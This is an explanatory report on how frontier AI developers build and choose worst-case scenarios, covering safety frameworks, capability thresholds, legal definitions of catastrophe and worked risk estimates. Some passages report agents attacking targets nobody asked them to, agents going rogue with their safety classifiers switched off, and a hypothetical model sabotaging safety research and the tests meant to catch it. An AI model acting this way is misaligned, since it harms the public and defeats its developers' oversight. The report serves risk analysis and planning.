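# How frontier AI developers use worst-case scenarios in risk planning

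## What worst-case scenarios are and what they are for

A worst-case scenario is a description of a very harmful course of events that planners use to test or shape a plan. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, write scenarios about events like a terrorist making a biological weapon with a model's help, or a model escaping its developer's control. They use these scenarios to help decide which abilities to test for, which safeguards to build, how to respond in an emergency and how fast to develop the technology. Military strategists, oil companies, nuclear engineers and bank regulators used the method long before AI developers did, and for rather different purposes.

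One scenario that AI executives take seriously is a cyberattack by AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long series of actions on computers with little human direction. Curi's Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies anticipate a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts people off from their money, the internet, or even power and water. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a version set in 2030 in which the power is out in much of the country, people can't get cash from their banks, hospitals are running on limited backup power, and the government doesn't know who is behind the attack. Several of the former officials and security experts in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) also identified water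 and electricity as weak spots. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, says in Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) that agents could do damage around the world by breaking into just a handful of companies whose software is widely used.

Suppose this happens and the agents are running on one company's model. To judge whether they could stop it the same day, the company's staff need to know who would notice, how quickly they could cut the agents off, and who is allowed to give the order. A lot depends on where the agents run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Sabin that a commercial model gives defenders a chokepoint where they can watch activity and cut it off. Attackers who run an open model themselves face no such chokepoint, although they still have to pay for the computing power.

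The company also has to decide how to prepare for the same events over the next three years. It could fund research on containing agents, or tighten security around its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy). It could also build defensive tools for utilities, or slow down development. Hardly any of these measures would help if work on them started the day before they were needed, and having a well-drilled response team doesn't help the company choose which to fund.

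### Scenarios, forecasts and degrees of severity

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on causes and decision points. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and events can count against it. A scenario that never comes true can still be useful, for example if it leads someone to discover that an alarm is missing.

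People easily go from imagining a scenario to predicting it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the scenarios in the company's exercises are "not treated as inevitable". But Curi also reported that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expect one within six to twelve months. These beliefs are forecasts, which need evidence beyond the scenarios themselves.

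A claim by Anthropic's chief executive falls somewhere in between. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a claim about what agents might be able to do by then, not a prediction that they will do it. Amodei was extrapolating from an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe.

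Security specialists objected. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it runs across so many different networks and technologies. Sabin noted that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue during a hacking test, with their safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous activity) switched off. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show the steps. But Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti argued that a swarm doesn't have to be perfect, because thousands of agents making adequate decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption.

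Much of this dispute is about how severe a case people have in mind. The *worst conceivable case* is the most harmful thing anyone can describe, whether or not there is a known way to get there. Capture of the whole internet belongs here, at least until someone answers Dhamani's question about what "take over" means operationally. The *reasonable worst case* is the most severe version of a risk that planners still consider plausible enough to prepare for, once they have discounted highly unlikely variations. The British government uses this term in its National Risk Register, a public list of possible emergencies. An attack through a few shared software suppliers that closes banks and blacks out several cities for days might qualify. The *most likely case* is less dramatic, like the campaign Curi described against South Korean financial organisations. A lone hacker allegedly used AI tools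 to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers, with reported breaches at two banks.

A worst-case scenario can be plausible without being probable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, counts a risk as credible if there is a credible pathway to extreme harm, even when the harm is unlikely. It also admits that developers have limited evidence about these pathways and can speculate too much. Planners therefore have to judge which conceivable scenarios are reasonable, and revisit that judgement as models improve. CSIS recommends running exercises for both the most likely and the most dangerous cyberattacks, which helps planners avoid preparing only for the dramatic ones.

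### Readiness for an emergency and choice of strategy

Operational preparedness means having the people, tools and authority in place to detect, stop and recover from a specific emergency. Strategic planning means choosing long-term commitments, such as research priorities or the pace of development, when the future is uncertain. Planners can use the blackout scenario for either purpose, but they need different things from it in each case.

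| | Operational preparedness | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Could we stop this on Tuesday? | What should we build over the next three years? |
| Time horizon | Minutes to weeks, with the staff and tools of today | Years |
| Number of scenarios needed | One severe scenario for each kind of emergency | Several, which differ in ways that affect the choice |
| Product | Alarms, shutdown procedures, named people with authority, a list of gaps to fix | Commitments on research, spending and pace, with signs that would prompt a change |
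| Test of success | The team detects, stops and recovers from the emergency, in rehearsal or for real | The plan does tolerably well in several futures, including unwelcome ones |

One severe scenario can be enough to test readiness, because staff who can spot the agents, revoke their access and restore service in the hard case can probably cope with milder attacks that strain the same people and systems. They also don't need to know how probable the scenario is. If the only engineer who can shut down a model is asleep with the phone off, that problem is worth fixing whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 20%.

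Preparing for one worst-case scenario helps less with failures that depend on different people and systems. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the industry and its regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, where automatic equipment has to react very fast. They had given less thought to smaller failures, where the slower decisions of human operators matter more. The accident involved a valve that stuck open, and it confused the operators in the control room. An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Outsiders misusing its public service and agents escaping from its own test environment call for different logs and controls, and probably different staff, so a successful drill for one is weak evidence that the developer is ready for the other.

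Choosing a strategy is harder because a company bears the downsides of its strategy in every future, and a scenario describes only one. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing development for a year means losing 10 units of value whatever happens, and prevents 100 units of damage if agents would otherwise have carried out the attack. If the probability of that attack is *p*, slowing down is worth it when 100*p* is greater than 10, which means *p* must be above 10%. A more detailed account of the blackout might improve the estimate of 100, but it would not help establish *p*.

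Nor does the benefit depend on the attack alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published policy on catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. To put that into the example, let *q* be the probability that rivals slow down too, and suppose that slowing down alone adds 20 units of damage in the attack future. The expected value of slowing is then

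*p* × [100*q* − 20(1 − *q*)] − 10.

When *p* is 20% and *q* is 90%, slowing down is better by 7.6 units. If *q* falls to 50%, slowing down is worse by 2 units. The best strategy changes even though the attack and its probability stay the same.

Similarly, Amodei's case for slowing down depends on more than the swarm scenario. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators; the rest would depend on coordination across the industry and then globally. He also wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. Someone could accept his swarm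 scenario in full and still reject the strategy because they disagree about rivals or about what researchers would do with another year. Formal decision rules for comparing plans across futures require more than one future.

### Where the practice came from

Kahn did his early work on scenarios at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed possible nuclear wars in a table, from 2 million American dead to 160 million, and estimated how long the economy would take to recover from each. He wanted officials to see that these outcomes were all terrible but different, and that preparation could change which one the country faced. Some readers were appalled, and James Newman, reviewing the book in *Scientific American*, treated it as a tract on mass murder. RAND still runs exercises on extreme events. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux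 and colleagues draw lessons from a robot insurgency scenario, part of a series on the "day after" artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, used scenarios to try to change how managers understood their business. In two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles, he explained that forecasts tend to work while the world stays much the same and fail at the big shifts, when managers most need them. Shell's first scenarios were little help because they only combined uncertainties everyone already knew about. The later ones, from the early 1970s, set out why oil-producing countries might restrict supply, which prepared managers for a price shock like the one in 1973. Wack came to favour presenting one surprise-free view of the future and two quite different ones.

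Nuclear engineers must design plants to withstand certain imagined accidents, called design-basis accidents, without endangering the public. For American water-cooled reactors, one example is a sudden, complete break of the largest coolant pipe, and federal rules require emergency cooling that keeps the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Bank stress tests use imagined recessions in a similar way. In 2009, US regulators tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could absorb two years of losses in a recession deeper than most economists expected, with unemployment averaging 10.3% in 2010. Ten fell short, by about $75 billion in total, and had to add that much capital. The regulators didn't have to expect this recession in order to check whether the banks could survive it and keep lending.

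According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers have drawn on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security. The hard part to copy is the standard for what counts as safe enough. Nuclear engineers can often work from historical failure rates of components, while AI developers mostly have qualitative estimates and expert opinion. AI developers also have to plan for deliberate misuse and for a technology with no single intended use.

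### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

AI developers come closest to setting a pass mark in their safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI still described its framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. These are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them or might have reached them. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has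 to judge whether its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model or, at some levels, training it further.

Developers derive these thresholds from scenarios. METR reports that Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Meta starts from scenarios that could end in catastrophe and considers how far a model would uniquely enable someone to carry them out.

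OpenAI has two thresholds for the cyberattack scenario. A model counts as "High" if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. A model counts as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

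Developers often can't tell for certain whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. Six months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

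Thresholds also apply only to the company that sets them. For AI that could fully automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold includes ambitious security research and detailed logging of its AI development. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

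## Choosing which worst cases to plan for

A developer can think of far more disasters than it can prepare for. Each scenario it plans for needs experts to design tests, engineers to build safeguards, and people to redo both as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers only four threats. The company argues that studying a few closely will produce better safeguards than spreading its staff thinly over many, and that some of the work will carry over to other threats. Threats left off the list get less attention, so how a developer chooses matters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published their selection rules in enough detail to compare.

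### The rules developers publish

Anthropic looks for threats that combine high damage with high likelihood. Sometimes its staff roughly estimate expected damages by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results, and sometimes they reason informally. AI must also clearly add to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or not very damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get. If they would be, it leans towards prevention.

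OpenAI applies five tests, and a risk must pass all of them before the company fully tracks the capability behind it:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
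- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of, say, 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then maps the pathways that could lead to each one and the abilities a model would need, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One of these outcomes is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose network follows best security practice. In the matching scenario, a model gets into the network, finds sensitive data and steals it, far more cheaply than a criminal could buy the same service. To do this, the model would need to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. OpenAI acknowledges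 that Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria, so the two companies ask similar questions, though they start from different points.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Threats with high expected damage | Capabilities that could lead to severe harm | Catastrophic outcomes |
| Likelihood | Weighed together with damage | A plausible causal pathway is enough | A plausible causal pathway is enough |
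| What AI must add | A clear role beyond other technologies | Something out of reach with 2021 tools | The model must "uniquely enable" the scenario |
| Role of tests | Weak early warning is a reason to focus on prevention | No full tracking without a workable test | New assessments for each new threat scenario |
| Slow harms | Eligible | Only if irremediable | Only if irremediable |
| Latest sign that the rules apply | February 2026 | May 2026 | 2025 |

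Companies revise these rules often. Anthropic issued its criteria under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and planned a new risk report every three to six months, so the February list may already have changed. OpenAI's five tests date from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company reaffirmed the framework that contains them. Meta's framework dates from February 2025, and Stelling and colleagues treated it as current when they studied it later that year. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Anyone judging a company's choice of scenarios needs to know which version applied at the time.

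### Three candidates

One scenario that fits all three sets of rules well is a person with basic training in biology who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology describes almost the same case, in which a model gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Anthropic includes the scenario among its four threats, and Meta's method could reach it by working back from a deliberate outbreak.

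The main difficulty is Anthropic's comparison with history, because biological attacks have been rare. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) gives a specific reason to expect AI to change that, which it credits to Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk. Few people have had both the knowledge to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one, and a capable model could give that knowledge to people who have only the desire. Anthropic planned for this scenario even though, in February 2026, it still judged the overall risk from its models in this area to be very low but not negligible.

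AI-written posts and conversations might gradually change what a country believes over several years. OpenAI removed this kind of risk, persuasion, from its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI did not say which test persuasion had failed, but the last is the most likely, since a slow drift in opinion is not instantaneous and the public might be able to correct it. It is also doubtful that persuasion is "net new", because governments were running influence campaigns long before 2021.

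Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories in OpenAI's new framework while others raised concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, leaves it off its list of four. Anthropic's criteria don't obviously rule it out, since the damage could be very large and a gradual change in opinion gives little early warning.

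The last candidate is an AI system that sabotages safety research. For example, a developer might use one model to run safety experiments on the next, and the model might alter the results. This would cause no immediate harm, but the developer might release a dangerous model a year later because it trusted the experiments. Anthropic includes such sabotage among its four threats because it could make other catastrophes much more likely. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 2% and successful sabotage raised it to 3%, the extra percentage point would add half as much expected harm as the original risk. Planners would still have to discount that added harm for the chance that the sabotage never happens. Anthropic also expects early work on this threat to help it prepare for others.

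OpenAI puts this ability in a "research category" called Undermining Safeguards. Research categories cover capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that cause no direct harm but could weaken defences against other risks. Sabotage therefore matters to OpenAI mostly when combined with another dangerous capability. If a model is already dangerous in biology, for example, OpenAI's case for its safeguards must hold up even if the model tries to undermine them. Under Meta's method, sabotage would probably appear only as a step towards some other outcome.

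Much of this disagreement is about threats that are hard to measure. OpenAI's rule makes sense for setting thresholds, because a threshold can't trigger anything if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but it is a weaker reason to prepare less for a threat. A model that can quietly sabotage safety research may also be able to sabotage the tests meant to detect this, so the threat could be hardest to measure when it is most serious.

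The rules also lead OpenAI and Anthropic to treat a blackout caused by AI agents differently. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, but the four threats Anthropic considered in February 2026 did not include outsiders using its models to hack. Anthropic assigned that problem to its threat intelligence research instead of the risk report.

Developers also differ on the baseline they use to judge how much risk AI adds. OpenAI's is fixed at roughly 2021. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" condition, a model might not count as dangerous if a rival already sells one that gives the same help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that a moving baseline can create a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk keeps rising although no single release seems to add much.

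### How bad "catastrophic" has to be

Developers and lawmakers use the same words for very different amounts of harm.

| Definition | How much harm |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident |
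| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |

An AI-driven cyberattack that shut down several hospitals and killed 60 patients would meet the definition of catastrophic risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws. The same attack would fall far short of the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where the financial figure is more than a hundred times higher. OpenAI says it set that threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic gives no number. It uses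 "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

Each of these companies therefore works with a legal definition and a more demanding one of its own. A company can truthfully say that it assesses catastrophic risks while reserving its closest scrutiny for events on the scale of a pandemic, so the claim is clear only if the company says which definition it is using.

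None of these definitions includes a probability, either. Stelling and colleagues found that no company stated how likely a severe harm could be before the risk became unacceptable. A definition based only on severity treats a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths the same as a one-in-a-million chance. Planners therefore need a separate way to estimate how likely a scenario is once they have chosen it.

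### What the law obliges developers to consider

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The law covers three kinds of incident. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's still unclear what counts as a violation.

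The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios for each risk they identify.

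The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designed to meet both sets of rules, covers those four risks. Two of the candidates that OpenAI doesn't fully track are therefore back on one of its lists. Manipulation of public opinion has its own category. Sabotage comes under loss of control, where one example of a dangerous ability is hiding flaws in software so well that they survive expert review.

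These scenarios are all on the list, but they don't get equal treatment. In May 2026 OpenAI was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, though it estimated the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and set no capability levels that would call for a response. Most of its levels for loss of control were exploratory too. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. That seems reasonable, because a campaign is a pattern across many accounts and messages, which a test of the model alone wouldn't show. But OpenAI would then be relying on catching a campaign after it had started.

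### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it described an exemplary version. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all the results.

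Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so comparing a young industry with aviation only partly explains the low scores.

The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and OpenAI scored highest at 32%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most didn't explain why they had chosen those areas. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but didn't explain why the risks they excluded didn't meet those criteria. Cohere said it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because research on how likely these were to cause real harm was too immature.

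Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. The best example was xAI's breakdown of biological and chemical weapon design into five steps. No company published probability or severity scores for its scenarios, and none committed to updating them with red-team findings. Every company scored 10% or less on having a process to discover new kinds of risk.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. A developer could have an excellent team looking for new threats and not mention it, or promise to look for them and never hire anyone to do it. G42 came third, but SaferAI helped it write its framework. The study also used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, so its scores don't reflect the criteria Anthropic published in February 2026.

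### Scenarios nobody has imagined

The near-zero scores for finding new risks support a broader objection to planning from lists. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that any list of imagined disasters will be incomplete, possibly in ways that prove fatal. They wrote in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long concerned with extinction from AI, but not on the institute's behalf. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where you must avoid the mines you can detect and build better detectors, but also avoid the mines you can't yet detect. They found almost nothing in the frameworks about how to do the last of these.

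They also question Google DeepMind's method of setting thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow a known path to harm, because there may be no single minimum. A model might help to engineer a pathogen because it has a lot of practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn almost any skill, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. A company that tests only for biological knowledge could miss a model that is dangerous because it plans and delegates well. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed others that nobody thought to list.

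Leaving out a known threat can be just as much of a problem. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues respond that a good reason to exclude it would be evidence that the risk is below some stated percentage, and that a lack of understanding doesn't provide that evidence. They want developers to estimate the total risk they create, including risk from unidentified causes, and to say how much risk they would accept.

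An estimate of the risk from unidentified causes seems nearly impossible to check. Collman and colleagues concede that it might be a guess, but they think publishing a guess is better than publishing nothing, which in practice treats that risk as zero. Their argument is strong for deciding whether to keep developing more powerful AI, because that decision depends on the total risk. It is less useful for deciding what monitoring to install, because engineers can't work out what to look for from an estimate of unknown threats. Some of their complaints about wording are out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the framework versions they reviewed, but the study of twelve frameworks looked at newer versions from both companies and found much the same gap.

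Carpenter and colleagues think that planners can at least reduce the number of worst cases that nobody has imagined. Their proposal, "dark speculation", borrows from terrorism insurance in the United States, where a federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one example, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta and the wind spreads radioactive caesium. The insurers get the date, the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods affected, and have to work out what they would owe.

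For AI, one group would write equally detailed stories about catastrophes. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely each catastrophe was and how much damage it would do. The organisers would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and commission another story. Each round would make people think about an event that nobody had imagined before.

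Suppose a particular attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, so its expected cost is $500 million a year. An analyst who works mainly from past events might have a 20% chance of thinking of it. On average, that analyst's estimate will be too low by 80% of $500 million, or $400 million a year. The general formula for the shortfall is

(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*,

where *π* is the chance that the analyst would have thought of the scenario anyway, *λ* is the expected number of such events per year and *ξ* is the average loss from each one. Adding this up over every scenario gives the total that the analyst has missed.

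The formula takes the underwriters' estimates as its standard. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero. That assumption can't be checked for an event that has never happened. The calculation shows the cost of leaving out a real risk, but not whether underwriters would price the risk correctly.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is meant to help with this. People who spend weeks on a frightening story may come to find it likely, and an underwriter who had no part in it is freer to call it far-fetched. The separation won't help much if the underwriters are just as anxious as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues also want stories to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. That may be the most useful feature for a developer, who can put a safeguard at that point.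 In their example of a nerve agent attack on the New York subway, the attacker asks a model suspicious questions, and the authorities could respond by checking laboratories for the ingredients.

The method has problems that terrorism insurers don't face to the same degree. An AI system with harmful goals might avoid the scenarios that humans have described and look for one they haven't. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, though secrecy would make it harder for companies to learn from one another. Analysts who have worked through dozens of scenarios might also underestimate what they haven't thought of. So far the method is a proposal with a mathematical model, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

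Engineers in other industries have simpler ways to imagine failures. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a system part by part and applies words like "no", "more" and "less" to find out what could go wrong. Applied to a model's monitoring system, "no" might mean that the alerts stop, and "more" that staff get so many that they ignore them. In a fishbone diagram, the team works backwards from a disaster, drawing it as the head of a fish and its possible causes as the bones. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed such methods for systems with much clearer boundaries than a general-purpose AI model. The fishbone technique, for example, works poorly for risks that come from competition between developers.

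Records of past AI incidents are of limited help, because people report them voluntarily and tend to report the ones that attract attention. Published catalogues of AI risks can help developers notice risks they would otherwise miss, but they can also look more complete than they are. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unprecedented events as an unsolved problem. They also say that developers concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less systematic attention to where people will use it and what it will have access to. The same model could be fairly harmless in a chat window and dangerous with control over a power station, and a list of its capabilities would not distinguish the two situations.

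## Turning a scenario into a chain of steps that can be estimated

It is hard to estimate directly how likely someone is to kill thousands of people with an AI model's help. It is easier to estimate how many people try, where they usually fail, and whether a model would help them there. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long broken risks down this way, using event trees, which start from a fault and follow what could happen next, and fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its causes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods and recommends that AI developers break their own scenarios into steps small enough to measure.

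For misuse, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Name the actor, with their skills, resources and aims.
2. List the steps between the intention and the harm.
3. Find the step where most attempts fail.
4. Estimate how much the model helps there, compared with the other tools the actor could use.
5. Take away the help that safeguards would block.
6. Estimate the harm from one success.
7. Write down where each number came from and what would change it.

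The actor comes first because the other answers depend on it. A state laboratory may gain almost nothing from a model that explains standard techniques, while a beginner may gain a lot.

### A misuse example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. The actors are small groups with basic training in biology who want to make a known biological weapon, and ten groups make a serious attempt each year.

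| Step | Chance of success unaided | With an unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the materials | 20% | 20% |
| Produce a working weapon | 2% | 10% |
| Avoid arrest before the attack | 50% | 50% |
| Release the weapon effectively | 50% | 50% |
| All four steps | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Each percentage is the chance that a group that has completed the earlier steps will complete that one, so multiplying them gives the chance of completing all four. Production is the hardest step, so help there can make the most difference. Raising the chance of completing it from 2% to 10% makes overall success five times as likely. Perfect help with the release could at most double the overall chance, because half of the groups that get that far would succeed without help. If a later model raised the chance of completing production to 50%, obtaining the materials would become the hardest step, and planners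 would have to focus on that step instead.

Without AI, ten attempts at 0.1% give 0.01 successes a year, or about one a century. With an unrestricted model they give 0.05, so the model adds 0.04. If safeguards deny help to nine in ten attempts, it adds only a tenth of that, or 0.004. In general, the number of successes the model adds each year is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (1 − *s*),

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of success without and with the model's help, and *s* is the share of attempts that safeguards keep from getting that help.

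If each success kills 10,000 people, the model adds 40 expected deaths a year when the safeguards work and 400 when they fail. These are long-run averages, because nobody would die in nearly every year and 10,000 people would die in a rare one. Neither figure includes the 100 deaths a year expected without AI.

A developer that isn't sure its safeguards will hold can combine the two cases. If there is a 5% chance that the safeguards fail completely, the expected number is 95% of 40 plus 5% of 400, or 58 deaths a year. About a third of those deaths come from the case where the safeguards fail, so it could be worth spending quite a lot to make failure less likely.

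The value of *s* should reflect whether the group ends up with the help it needed, which is easy to confuse with the share of harmful messages a filter blocks. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful messages may stop fewer than 90% of attempts if each attempt involves hundreds of messages and some get through. It may stop more than 90% if the developer bans accounts after the first blocked message.

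Keeping *N* at ten is also an assumption. If the model's existence led another ten groups to try, and the safeguards failed, there would be 0.1 successes a year instead of 0.01. The model would then add 900 expected deaths rather than 400, even though it helped each group by the same amount.

A developer can also do the calculation in reverse, starting with the risk it is willing to accept and working out the safeguards it needs. Campos and colleagues call the acceptable level a risk tolerance. It could be a number, or a scenario with a probability attached, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Once the developer has set the tolerance, the model's level of ability determines the minimum standard for its safeguards. In the invented example, a developer that accepts 0.01 added successes a year has to deny help to at least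 75% of attempts. If its next model would add 0.2 successes a year without safeguards, the requirement rises to 95%.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation, where the US standard for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Without one, developers still choose a level of risk when they choose their safeguards, but outsiders can't see what it is.

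### How caution compounds

Planners who don't trust their numbers often replace them with more pessimistic ones. Doing this for every input can produce an absurd total, even if each change seems prudent on its own. The next table shows this for the example, with the 10,000 deaths split into the number of people exposed and the share of them who die.

| Input | Central value | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
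| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of success added by the model | 0.4 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |
| Share of attempts that get help despite safeguards | 10% | 30% |
| People exposed in a successful attack | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of exposed people who die | 10% | 30% |
| Added deaths a year | 40 | 9,720 |

Each cautious value is three times the central one, so multiplying the five cautious values gives a result 243 times as high. To see how extreme that is, suppose each central value is a median, which is as likely to be too low as too high, and each cautious value is a 95th percentile, with a 5% chance that the truth is worse. Suppose also that the five errors are independent and lognormal. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. The lognormal distribution often suits estimates that could be wrong by some multiple.

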